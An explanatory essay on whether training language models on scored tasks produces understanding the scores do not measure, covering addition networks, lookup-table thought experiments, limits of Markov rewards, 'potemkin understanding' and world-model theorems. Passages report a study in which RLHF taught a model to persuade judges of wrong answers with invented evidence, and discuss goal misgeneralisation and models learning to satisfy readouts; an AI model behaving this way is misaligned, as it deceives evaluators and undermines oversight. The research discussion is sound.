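# Whether training on tasks can produce capacities that the tasks need but do not measure

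## What it means for a task to need a capacity that it does not measure

Machine learning lets developers build a computer system without writing out the steps of its job. They start with a system that does the job badly, score its performance, and let a program make many small changes that improve the score. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is first scored on predicting the next word of a text, and later on producing answers that people or automatic checks approve.

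Training a language model to predict text does not measure whether the model grasps what the text is about. But some texts, such as a worked proof or the last page of a detective story, seem almost impossible to predict without that grasp. Some people therefore think that training on the right tasks might produce understanding as a by-product, because the tasks need it. Sceptics answer that a good score shows only that the system is good at getting the score. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because a task can "need" a capacity in at least three different ways and "understanding" covers several things.

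### How training works

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Adam Newgas's *next token prediction is a misleading term* (2026) describes how a language model gets its parameters. Developers cut text into pairs, each containing a stretch of text and the token (roughly, the word) that comes next. The model reads the stretch and gives a probability for every possible next token. The training program then changes the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable, and repeats this tens of trillions of times. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model writes whole responses, each response receives a score, and the training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

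In prediction the score is usually a loss, a number that training lowers. For one token it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 pays 0.69; at 0.99 it pays only 0.01. If θ stands for the parameters and L for the loss on the current examples, one step of training is

new θ = old θ − η∇L

where ∇L lists how fast the loss would rise with each parameter, and η is a small step size. Reinforcement learning raises a reward where prediction lowers a loss, but it too moves the parameters towards whatever improved the number.

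Now take a learner whose only training is on sums of two ten-digit numbers. The *task* is a set of situations together with a rule for what counts as doing well in them: here, all pairs of ten-digit numbers, and the rule that the answer must be their total. The *specification* is the written form of what the designers want, meaning the practice sums, the answer key and the formula for marking. The *score* is the number that comes out of the marking. A *capacity* is a standing ability to handle a whole class of cases, including cases that nobody ever tests, and the one of interest here is knowing how to carry. Consider

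5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,448 = 10,000,000,003.

In the units column, 5 and 8 make 13, so a 1 carries to the next column. Every other column totals 9, and the carried 1 makes it 10, so the carry continues through the leftmost column. A learner that added each column but dropped the carries would answer 9,999,999,993.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) ran an experiment very close to this example in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. They trained 46 small transformers (the network design behind language models) on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Each training step used 64 questions, and the loss was the logarithmic penalty above, averaged over the symbols of the answer, with no term for carries.

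The score can therefore influence carrying only through the answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) makes the general point that a model learns to draw a distinction when doing so improves prediction, and not otherwise. The size of the improvement also matters. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023), an earlier study of the same kind of network, estimates that learning to add the two digits in a column cuts the loss by about 50 per cent, while learning to pass a carry through a column that totals nine cuts it by about 5 per cent, because few sums require it.

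### Three learners with good scores

If the learner now gets nearly every practice sum right, it may have learned the procedure. Of the 46 networks that Quirke and colleagues trained, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions, and 27 of those could add. All 27 contained the same working parts. One part sorts each column into "certainly carries" (the digits total ten or more), "certainly does not" (eight or less) and "depends on the column to the right" (exactly nine). Another settles each uncertain column by going through the columns to its right until it reaches one that is certain. In the four networks that the researchers studied most closely, switching only the deciding carry signal changed exactly the answer digit it should have. The networks could not have memorised the answers, because even five-digit addition has ten billion different questions and the networks had about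 ten million parameters.

This method differs from the one children learn at school. The networks write the leftmost digit first, so they have to work out every carry before they write anything. Larger networks don't learn the school method either. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that networks of up to 100 million parameters, and a billion-parameter model already trained on ordinary text, all learned addition in a reversed, non-human order. A network can have the capacity even if its method is unusual. Hector Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, points to a way of multiplying, discovered in 1962, that takes far fewer steps than the school method and looks quite unlike it, but is still plainly multiplication. "Knowing how to carry" therefore has to mean having some procedure that gets the carries right in every case.

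Alternatively, the learner may have acquired something else that gives the same answers as the procedure on the cases tried. Quirke and Barez's 2023 network had a single layer and was trained on 1.8 million of the ten billion five-digit addition questions. It handled ordinary carries and sums like 45 + 55, but was unreliable on 445 + 555, where the carry has to pass through several columns. Quirke and colleagues put this design's accuracy at 99 per cent and give 555 + 446 = 0901 as a typical error.

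A test of random sums can miss a failure on long carries. A carry crosses a column only if the column's two digits total nine, which happens about one time in ten, so each further column that a carry must cross makes the case ten times rarer. A carry that runs the whole length of two ten-digit numbers turns up less than once in two billion random sums. A learner that failed only on those sums would almost certainly get full marks on a test of a million random sums, and no measure computed from that test could distinguish it from a learner that carries properly. Quirke and colleagues knew that long carries make addition hard, so they looked for them, found the failures, and put many more such sums into the training data.

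Large language models have tended to fall somewhere between these two outcomes. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59. One mechanism estimated the total at around 92, another identified the last digit as 5, a third identified the last two digits as 95, and the answer came from all three together. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sets out the dispute over whether such models follow a general procedure. Models that did well on ordinary sums did badly when the sums used unfamiliar symbols, and some gave different answers to A + B and B + A. The failures with unfamiliar symbols are fairly weak evidence against a general procedure, since reading a new notation is a separate skill from adding. Totals that change with the order of the numbers are much harder to reconcile with an understanding of addition.

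A learner can have the procedure and use it for a different goal, so even good proof of a capacity does not show what the system will do with it. Suppose that during training an automatic checker always accepted the correct total and no other. A learner that has learned to produce correct totals and one that has learned to produce accepted totals would then behave identically. With a faulty checker their answers would differ, but both would still need to carry, the first to find the true total and the second to work out which false total the checker will accept. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Scott Alexander, 2026) gives the human example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction. Researchers call the machine version goal misgeneralisation.

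### What "the task presupposes the capacity" can mean

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, states that "Predicting tokens requires understanding the world". Newgas more cautiously says that to continue "Nine plus nine makes", a model has to know the maths, or at least to have memorised it. If memorising is enough, whether the task requires knowing the maths depends on how strong a sense of "requires" is meant.

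In its strongest form, the claim that a task needs a capacity means that no possible system could succeed at the task without that capacity. Addition is a counterexample, because a printed table of totals would give the right answers even though a table cannot carry digits. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the equivalent for conversation, a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible exchange up to some length. Any task with a finite number of cases has a table like this, at least in principle, so the strongest form of the claim is false for almost every training task anyone could use.

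A weaker claim is that no system of limited size could succeed without the capacity. Levesque supports this with a thought experiment about a person who cannot add, shut in a room with a book that lists the total for every possible set of twenty ten-digit numbers. The book would need 10^200 entries, which no physical object could hold, whereas a table for two ten-digit numbers would need 10^20, which he judged just about possible to build. Without the book, Levesque argues, the only way to find the totals is to split the numbers up, add the pieces and combine the results, and any procedure that does this for any numbers it is given is addition.

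That argument is persuasive when performance is perfect, but it fails when performance is merely excellent. The single-layer network was far too small to store a table, and it did take the numbers apart, yet it could not handle a long carry. A claim that a system of limited size needs a capacity must therefore specify how well the system performs. A small system must be able to carry if it gets every sum right, but not necessarily if it gets 99 per cent of random sums right.

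Levesque also argues that even a flawless table of sums would not amount to knowing how to add, because people normally use that phrase to mean "a general competence". Someone who has memorised all 10^20 totals would not know how to add a third number, whereas a short booklet of pencil-and-paper rules would need perhaps one more page to cover numbers of any length. The definition of a capacity therefore has to include untested cases.

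The weakest claim is that a particular training process is unlikely to find a system that does well without the capacity, even if small systems of that kind exist. More exactly, for a given network design, set of data, score and length of training, nearly all the high-scoring systems that training would produce have the capacity. This can be true when both stronger claims are false. If either stronger claim is true of a task, the weakest claim follows for any system that meets the same standard of success and the same limit on size.

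The claim that training will find a capacity is also the one that depends most on the details of training. A one-layer network trained on ordinary data failed to handle long carries. Networks with two or three layers, trained with extra hard cases, mostly did handle them, though 17 of the 46 still missed the researchers' standard. Beckmann and Queloz describe a small network learning clock-style arithmetic that moved from memorised answers to a general rule only when training also penalised large parameters. Nobody could have predicted that from the task alone. A claim about what training will find therefore has to rest on training many systems and examining them, or on a theory of learning good enough to predict the result.

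Alexander's account of how a child learns to add shows how easily the claims can be confused. He says, while admitting that he is oversimplifying, that the child learned addition partly because only the mechanism of addition correctly predicted the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". But a memorised fact predicts "six" just as well. The argument gets stronger as the sums get longer, the child's memory gets smaller and mistakes are penalised more heavily.

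### Understanding as a set of abilities

Understanding involves more than a single capacity such as carrying. Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2015) gives an account that makes it testable. In this account, a person understands why something is so if they have the right belief about the reason and a group of related abilities. Someone who understands why the total above begins with a 1 can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can conclude from the columns of nines and the carry from the units that the total will gain a digit, and they can supply the reason when shown the extra digit. They can also do both for a similar sum they have not seen before. A pupil who has memorized the explanation has the right belief but lacks most of these abilities. Some philosophers reply that the abilities come with properly knowing a correct explanation and add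 nothing to it, but both sides accept that understanding involves them.

A score on totals measures very little of what is on Hills's list. It tests whether someone can get from the digits to the answer, in both old and new sums, but not whether they can explain the answer. Levesque points out that someone who memorises his booklet of rules knows how to add, even though they may never have heard of addition. So long sums could require carrying without requiring an understanding of why carrying works. Much of what people hope to get from training on hard tasks is this kind of understanding, and evidence that a task requires a skill does not settle whether it requires the understanding too.

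Beckmann and Queloz start from a model's internal workings. They take understanding to consist in seeing connections, and they distinguish three kinds in language models. *Conceptual* understanding is a single internal feature that responds to the same thing however it is presented, such as a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. *State-of-the-world* understanding links such features into facts and, at its best, updates them as things change. *Principled* understanding is a compact mechanism that generates the answers to a whole class of questions instead of storing them. The mechanism for carrying digits in the small addition networks looks like a clear case.

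The two accounts can disagree about the same system. Suppose a model passes all of Hills's tests by using many rules of thumb. By Hills's standard it understands, so long as the abilities hold up in similar cases. Beckmann and Queloz would hesitate, because even broad success in behaviour does not reveal whether a model relies on a few principles or many shortcuts, and they think a model that relies on many shortcuts deserves less trust. Even if understanding is a set of capacities, as Hills holds, what researchers find inside a model is still useful evidence about which abilities will hold up in untested cases.

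John Searle (1932–2025) would have rejected this approach. In a thought experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces to a 1980 article, Searle sits in a room and follows a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. The answers he passes out convince the people outside that someone in the room speaks Chinese, but he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running the same program does not understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks and handles symbols by their form without grasping what they mean. He later stated the conclusion in terms of consciousness and intentionality, which is the property of being about something, as thoughts are. If understanding requires these, no list of abilities is sufficient for it. Levesque replies that no such rulebook could exist unless learning it amounted to learning Chinese.

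We can ask what training on a score produces without deciding whether Searle is right, because the question is about abilities. Someone who thinks that no computer understands anything still has reason to ask whether a network will correctly handle a carry nine columns long if its training data contained none of that length.

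## Why a reward cannot score understanding itself

Even if understanding is a set of abilities, the usual argument is that developers can't reward those abilities directly. They have to compute a reward from something they can observe, but understanding includes what a system would do in cases nobody has observed. Teachers can test people's understanding because they know how people tend to go wrong, but nobody has the same knowledge about machines. Developers can still reward something observable that usually accompanies understanding. Training will then increase what they reward, and understanding may or may not increase with it.

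Most of this is sound, but the claim about unobserved cases needs some rewording, and the best-known evidence about how machines fail is open to several objections.

### Systems that behave alike

Let o stand for everything the evaluators record about one attempt at a task, which includes the answer and perhaps the written working and the time taken. The reward is a function R(o), so two systems that produce the same o get the same reward, however differently they produced it.

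The classic illustration is a machine with stored replies. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* used it to argue against the idea that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block imagined programmers listing every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one of them always talks sense. The list would be enormous but finite, since people can type only so many letters in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. It can continue this way for the whole hour. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers.

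He compares it with the case of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. Jones is certain to score one point out of two against opponents who would normally beat him easily, and nobody could learn from the result how well he plays chess.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. By his rough figures, an hour's talk might use a hundred sentences, each from a stock of 10^15 meaningful ones, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that he was attacking a definition, which fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. That reply doesn't help with training, which happens on real computers. But a list that only has to earn full reward in training can be much shorter than Block's, because it needs entries only for the training prompts. A large network has room for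 one stored reply for each of a million prompts. Block also pointed out that real people misread things, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might get by with a modest list and some tricks.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's defect lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Even if that is right, evaluators would have to spot the defect in a transcript designed to read as perfectly sensible.

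Another response is to change the definition, so that sensible replies count as intelligent only if the system avoids a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answered that this concedes his point, since the new definition includes a condition about the inside of the machine. The change is still useful for training, because developers can score things other than behaviour, as they did with the penalty on large parameters that moved a small network from memorised answers to a general rule. However, that penalty measured size, and a compact system can still be wrong.

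Two systems that receive equal rewards can also develop differently, because each change to a system's parameters depends on how it produced its answer as well as on the reward. Training may well favour a system that works out its replies over one that looks them up. Because both receive the same reward, any such advantage would come from the design of the network and the training method, which together give a learner its inductive bias (a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well).

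Block's machine is a difficult case for anyone who defines understanding by abilities, since for an hour it can do whatever a sensible typist can. But its list covers only that hour. After that it has nothing to type, much like Levesque's person who had memorised the sum of every pair of numbers and then had to add a third.

### Cases that never come up

What a reward can express is partly a mathematical question. In the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, an agent moves between *states* by taking *actions*. A *transition function*, written τ, gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The agent's *policy*, π, is its rule for choosing actions, and it covers every state, including those the agent never enters. The reward R(s, a) is a single number for taking action a in state s. People call such a reward "scalar" because it is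 one number, and "Markovian" because it ignores everything that happened earlier. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect:

J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer, Alice, can convey to a learner, Bob, by choosing the reward function R. One of their examples has only two states. If Bob takes a certain action in the first state, he never reaches the second. Alice wants him to take that action, and she also wants him to do the right thing in the second state if he ever gets there. No reward can express this second requirement. Policies that take the action Alice wants in the first state and differ only in the second have the same value, because every term in the sum comes from the first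 state.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats this example as a violation of the assumption that nobody should prefer one policy to another if both bring about exactly the same things. That assumption seems reasonable for many goals, but developers usually train a system in one place to use it in another, so they have good reason to care about the second state. Alice can deal with this by sometimes starting Bob in that state, which amounts to testing the case, but she will have the same problem with any other case she has not thought to test.

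Some other limits on what rewards can express are easier to remove. In a grid where the state is just the agent's position, no Markovian reward makes the four policies that always move in one direction better than all others. If always going left and always going up are both best, then left and up are both best moves in every square, so a policy that zigzags between them is just as good. But if the state also includes the previous move, the designer can penalise turns. Abel and colleagues found an efficient method that, for a task in a finite environment, either produces a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and nearly every setting had some inexpressible tasks. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any one reward expressing it in all of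 them.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found a class of tasks with that last problem. Their main example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which requires the agent to keep a way back open, even if it never uses it. They call such tasks *modal*, the philosophers' term for matters of what is possible or necessary. For example, the claim that nothing *can* travel faster than light is modal because it goes beyond saying that nothing does.

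Their *modal reward*, R◇(s, a, τ), depends on the transition function as well as on the state and the action. It might give 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state that has no route back to the start. They then define two ways in which an ordinary reward R could match it:

- R is *contingently equivalent* to R◇, given one particular τ, if both rank all policies in the same order in that environment.
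- R is *robustly equivalent* to R◇ if both rank all policies in the same order whatever τ is.

They prove that for any modal reward and any single environment, some ordinary reward is contingently equivalent. The proof substitutes the known τ into R◇ and uses the resulting values as the ordinary reward. They also prove that no ordinary reward is robustly equivalent to a modal reward unless the modal reward is *vacuous*, meaning that its dependence on τ never affects the ranking. This follows almost immediately from the definition of "vacuous", so the theorem matters only if natural modal tasks are not vacuous.

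Suppose two rooms hold identical prizes, one behind an open archway and the other behind a door. In one building the door opens from both sides, so the rooms are equally good. In another building the door locks behind anyone who enters, so an agent that must be able to return should choose the archway. Going to either room and staying there involves the same states and actions in both buildings, so an ordinary reward has to give each trip the same total in both. It therefore can't rank the rooms as equal in one building and unequal in the other.

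A designer who knew which building the agent would be in could write a penalty for the door. Skalse and Abate consider this a poor solution, because the designer would have to work out by hand every state from which the agent can get back, and reinforcement learning is meant to handle unknown environments. They also outline an agent that could learn such tasks, though they do not build it. The agent would keep a running estimate of how well it could return to the start from each state, and its ordinary reward would fall to zero wherever that estimate was zero.

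The theorem does not prove that no reward can express understanding, because "the pupil should be able to do longer sums" is only analogous to "the agent should be able to return to the start". In Skalse and Abate's sense, the agent is able to return if the environment contains a route back, even if the agent would never find it, whereas understanding depends on what the agent itself would do. The two-state example is closer to that, though it too is about behaviour. Abel and colleagues left open whether reward can produce the right "attributes of cognition, not just behavior".

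There is also a good statistical reply: examiners don't need to test every case. If they draw cases at random from a wide range, the average mark estimates how often the system would succeed on the cases they didn't draw. If a system gets n random cases right in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on cases of that kind is below about 3/n, so a million correct sums put the rate below about three in a million. The same applies in training. Reinforcement learning raises the *expected* reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward on random sums is the probability that the system gets a random sum right, which is a fact about how it is disposed to behave. So although each reward depends only on what happened, the average measures an ability over whatever range of cases the developers sample from.

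The problem is the cases that sampling misses. Full-length carries are so rare that examiners would need about six billion random ten-digit sums to be fairly sure of seeing one. A test made up of two-number sums will never include a sum of three numbers or a request to explain carrying, however many sums it has. Quirke and colleagues could look for long carries on purpose only because they already knew where addition is hard.

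### Tests made for people

School exams rely on that kind of knowledge. A teacher who has watched a pupil carry correctly in a dozen varied sums usually concludes that the pupil can carry, because pupils who can't tend to get a sum wrong early on. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalized this reasoning in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

For a concept such as the haiku, let X be the set of all texts that bear on it, including definitions and supposed examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that labels every text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people hold, which are only some of the possible ones. A *keystone* is a minimal set of texts S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on S must equal f*. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get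 all their examples wrong in the same way, so a question or two is enough to catch the mistake.

Language models have their own set of possible interpretations, F_l. If every interpretation in F_l is also in F_h, a keystone tests models as well as it tests people. But if F_l contains interpretations that people don't have, a model can agree with f* on all of S and disagree with it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of the legend. The one-layer addition network, which has trouble with long carries, is a simple example.

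To find out how common the problem is, the researchers took 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to define each concept, and used a correct definition as the keystone. The models then had to say whether examples fitted the concept, write their own examples under set constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The material included poems from recent competitions, games that economics PhD students had written, and posts from a Reddit forum that behavioural scientists had labelled for signs of bias.

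The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time but often failed to apply them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that did not rhyme, and recognised this when asked. The researchers also ran two automatic tests. In one, a model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept and later judged whether it fit the concept. In the other, a model that had correctly answered a standard exam question wrote five related questions, answered them and marked its own answers.

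The published rates are not all on the same scale. For tasks that a guesser would get right half the time, the researchers doubled the error rate, so a rate of 1 means no better than guessing.

| What the model had to do | Published rate | Share of errors or disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Classify examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judge its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
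| Mark its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

In one failure from the last test, Claude wrote a question about two people, where one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call the 0.62 a lower bound because it does not count cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake.

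The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that a correct definition is a weak keystone even for humans, since students memorise definitions too and plenty of people can define a haiku but not write one. It adds that the researchers had no method for proving that a given keystone is sufficient, and that they tested no people, so nobody knows the normal human rate. These complaints seem fair to me. The post also objects to the paper's doubling of its figures, but the doubling affects less than the post supposes. The post halves the figures for generating and editing as well as classification, whereas the paper doubled only the classification figures in that table. The post's writer still takes the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would not fail 20 to 30 per cent of the time.

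Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the complaint about definitions. When they required several correct classifications as well as a definition before crediting a model with the concept, the models' performance on ten further questions improved only modestly. More seriously, the framework leaves no room for partial understanding or careless slips. Few poets would agree about every slant rhyme, yet by the framework's definition one wrong label anywhere in X means that f is not f*.

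Bad tests can also make models look worse than they are. When physicists re-examined six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), they traced 63 per cent of the apparent errors they audited to faults in the benchmarks, and many others to the graders. Nobody has shown that the potemkin data has faults on that scale, but much of it also depends on human labels for debatable cases.

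Newer work finds a gap between identifying a mental state and applying it, though its size varies widely. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models identify what a character knows or believes with how well they use it to predict or judge behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model identified the mental state 99.4 per cent of the time but applied it correctly only 27.5 per cent of the time. On a second benchmark, no model had a gap of more than 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model was better at the applied questions. Interventions such as getting the models to reason step by step closed part of the gap.

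That recovery affects how to interpret a failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations: the model lacks the capacity, has it but does not use it without prompting, or has the right information but does not connect it to its choice of action. If prompting helps, the capacity was probably there to some extent. The same work notes that people have this trouble too, since knowing the rules of chess is much easier than playing out several moves in one's head. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns against concluding from failures on particular tasks that a model lacks the general capability.

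So the potemkin rates are poor estimates of how much models understand, but the framework's main point doesn't depend on them. Anyone who infers understanding from a passed test assumes something about how the test-taker could fail, and for a machine that assumption needs its own evidence. Training on the test makes the assumption harder to defend, because it pushes the model towards any interpretation that agrees with f* on the test questions, including ones no person would hold.

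### Rewarding a stand-in

Developers can still reward something that usually goes with understanding, such as a clear explanation or sound written steps. Some reward the quality of a model's reasoning as well as its answers.

A simple model shows why this can work for a while. Let the grader's score for an explanation be P = U + E, where U is the part due to understanding and E is the part due to anything else that impresses the grader, such as fluency or confidence. Suppose that U and E are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Explanations that score 2 points above the mean will then average 1 point above the mean in understanding. Selecting the highest-scoring explanations therefore favours understanding, but the average gain in understanding is only half the gain in score.

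Training keeps changing the system in whatever direction raises P, rather than only selecting from a fixed set of candidates. If E is easier to improve than U, most of the later gains in P will come from E. A developer might correctly find at the start of training that good explanations go with understanding, but this may no longer be true by the end.

Human graders can be easy to impress. Block describes a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might respond with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

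In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with rewards meant to reflect human approval, then had people judge its answers under a time limit. On questions about long passages, the model also argued for its answers. Training made it better at convincing the judges but no better at answering, and the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtly faulty arguments. Judges with more time would presumably have caught more of this, so the result depends partly on the judges.

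Mancoridis and colleagues suggest building the detection of potemkins into training. Consistency would be a natural thing to reward, but a model could earn that reward without understanding, for example by writing haikus of 5, 8 and 5 syllables and then approving them. Their results show that two reasonable measures of understanding can give very different results even before training on either. OpenAI's o3-mini almost never disagreed with its own examples (0.03 on the doubled scale, where lower is better), yet its rate when marking its own answers was 0.66, worse than a competent model's should be. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were by far the least consistent about their examples, but had two of the three lowest rates on the marking test.

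Researchers can also read information from a network's internal activity, but training against such a readout can teach the network to satisfy the readout. There is also an impossibility theorem for eliciting latent knowledge, the related problem of getting a system to report facts that its evaluators can't observe.

A stand-in for understanding is less reliable the easier it is to fake. A system can easily memorise an explanation of carrying, but faking is harder if the grader follows the explanation with new sums, then a sum of three numbers, then a worked answer with a mistake to find. Each extra demand rules out some of the easier ways to score well without understanding. If the demands became so varied that no system that training could produce would meet them without understanding, developers would not have to score understanding itself. People could try to prove that a task makes such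 demands by studying the task and the learner.

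## When success on tasks proves that a system has a model of its world

Several researchers have proved theorems of this kind, though for a narrower capacity than understanding. A *world model* is information inside a system that suffices to predict how its environment will respond to actions. Someone who knows which streets in a town flood after rain and how long each route takes has a world model of the town, and can use it to plan new journeys. The theorems show that if a system succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct such a model. The oldest theorem assumes perfect success and proves rather little. Newer ones allow for mistakes and quantify how accurate the reconstructed model must be.

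### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, meaning anything that acts to keep outcomes steady while conditions vary. Their examples include an airport's control tower and the part of a cow's brain that keeps its blood at a constant temperature. Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome, which S and R determine together. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcome,

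H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes become more varied. They proved that the simplest regulator that makes H(Z) as low as possible has one fixed response to each state of the system. In symbols, there is a function h such that R = h(S).

To prove this, suppose that in some state a regulator's responses sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses in any given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator needs only one response for each state.

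Conant and Ashby called the regulator a model because the function h maps the system's states to the regulator's responses, and they thought the theorem could be the basis of a "theoretical neurology" in which brains have to model their surroundings. But such a function can be much less than what people usually mean by a model. A roof responds to all weather in the same way and keeps the room below dry, so it is an optimal regulator and, by this definition, a model of the weather. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the example of a regulator that copies the state of the system, and points out that the proof lets the regulator observe S perfectly, so it never has to infer anything.

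Wentworth's repair gives the regulator a memory and makes it uncertain about its task. The regulator first receives data, X, about the state S. It stores a summary, M, and loses the rest. Later it receives more information, Y, which determines what "game" it is playing, meaning which responses will work well in which states. It then has to respond using only M and Y.

Suppose someone looks at the sky in the morning and can leave themselves one note for the evening, when a friend will offer them a bet on whether it will rain tomorrow. If the bet is always at even odds, the note needs only the word "rain" or "dry". If the bet could be at any odds, the note has to contain the probability of rain, because any two different probabilities call for different decisions at some odds. If ink is expensive, the note should leave out everything else, such as the shapes of the clouds.

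Wentworth proves the general version. Suppose that the regulator plays optimally, that M holds as little information as optimal play allows, and that any two different probability distributions over S require different play for some Y. Then M and the probability distribution of S given X each determine the other. The variety of games requires M to contain this distribution, and the bottleneck excludes any other information. Without a bottleneck, a regulator could store all the raw data and interpret it later.

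This M is a model in a much fuller sense than a roof is. But the proof requires that the system play optimally and that its memory store only what it needs, and neither is true of real trained networks.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) mentions a more exact result for a narrower class of systems, the *internal model principle*, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976 for linear control systems. A controller that has to cancel a disturbance completely, even when the machinery it controls changes slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For example, a cruise control that holds a car's speed on a steady slope needs a part that keeps supplying a constant extra push after the error in speed has disappeared. A setting worked out in advance would be enough if neither the car nor the slope could ever change. To cancel a regular vibration, a controller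 needs an oscillator of the same frequency.

### Coping with changes to the environment

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) also start from the ability to cope with change, but they require much more of it. They describe an environment as a *causal Bayesian network*, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An *intervention* changes one variable from outside, and its effects spread along the arrows.

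Suppose a doctor diagnoses an illness from temperature readings. If a batch of thermometers reads two degrees too high, the readings change but the number of ill patients doesn't. If there is an outbreak, both change. Old records would show the same correlation between illness and high readings whichever caused the other, but a doctor who thought high readings caused the illness would adjust wrongly to at least one of these events.

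*Regret* is the amount by which an agent's expected score falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has zero regret under a large class of interventions, its decisions determine all the arrows and probabilities among the variables that affect its score. The class consists of *local* interventions, which change a variable based only on its own value (for example, by fixing it or adding a constant), and random mixtures of these.

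The mixtures make it possible to recover the probabilities. Suppose the doctor has no thermometer and must guess whether a patient is ill, scoring a point for a right guess. The doctor knows that someone has deliberately infected the patient with probability q and otherwise left them alone. If p is the ordinary rate of illness, the patient is ill with probability q + (1 − q)p, and the best guess changes from "well" to "ill" when this passes one half. A doctor whose guess changes at q = 0.375 must be acting as if p were 0.2. Richens and Everitt's algorithm finds many such switching points and uses them to solve for the whole network.

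If the agent's regret is a small δ instead of zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model gives enough information to find decisions with low regret.

The theorem requires that the decision not influence the variables that determine the score. It therefore covers prediction and diagnosis, but not treatment, because treatment changes the patient. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the theorem to some sequences of decisions that do influence those variables. The theorem also has rare exceptions, such as a variable that affects how widely the results vary but not their average.

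A more serious limitation is that the agent directly knows which intervention has taken place. A real doctor would have to work out from the evidence that the thermometers were faulty. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, the agent sees only its own history, so any world model has to be in its memory.

### Succeeding at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment is a *controlled Markov process*, a Markov decision process without the reward. P is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, the number of states is finite, and the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in.

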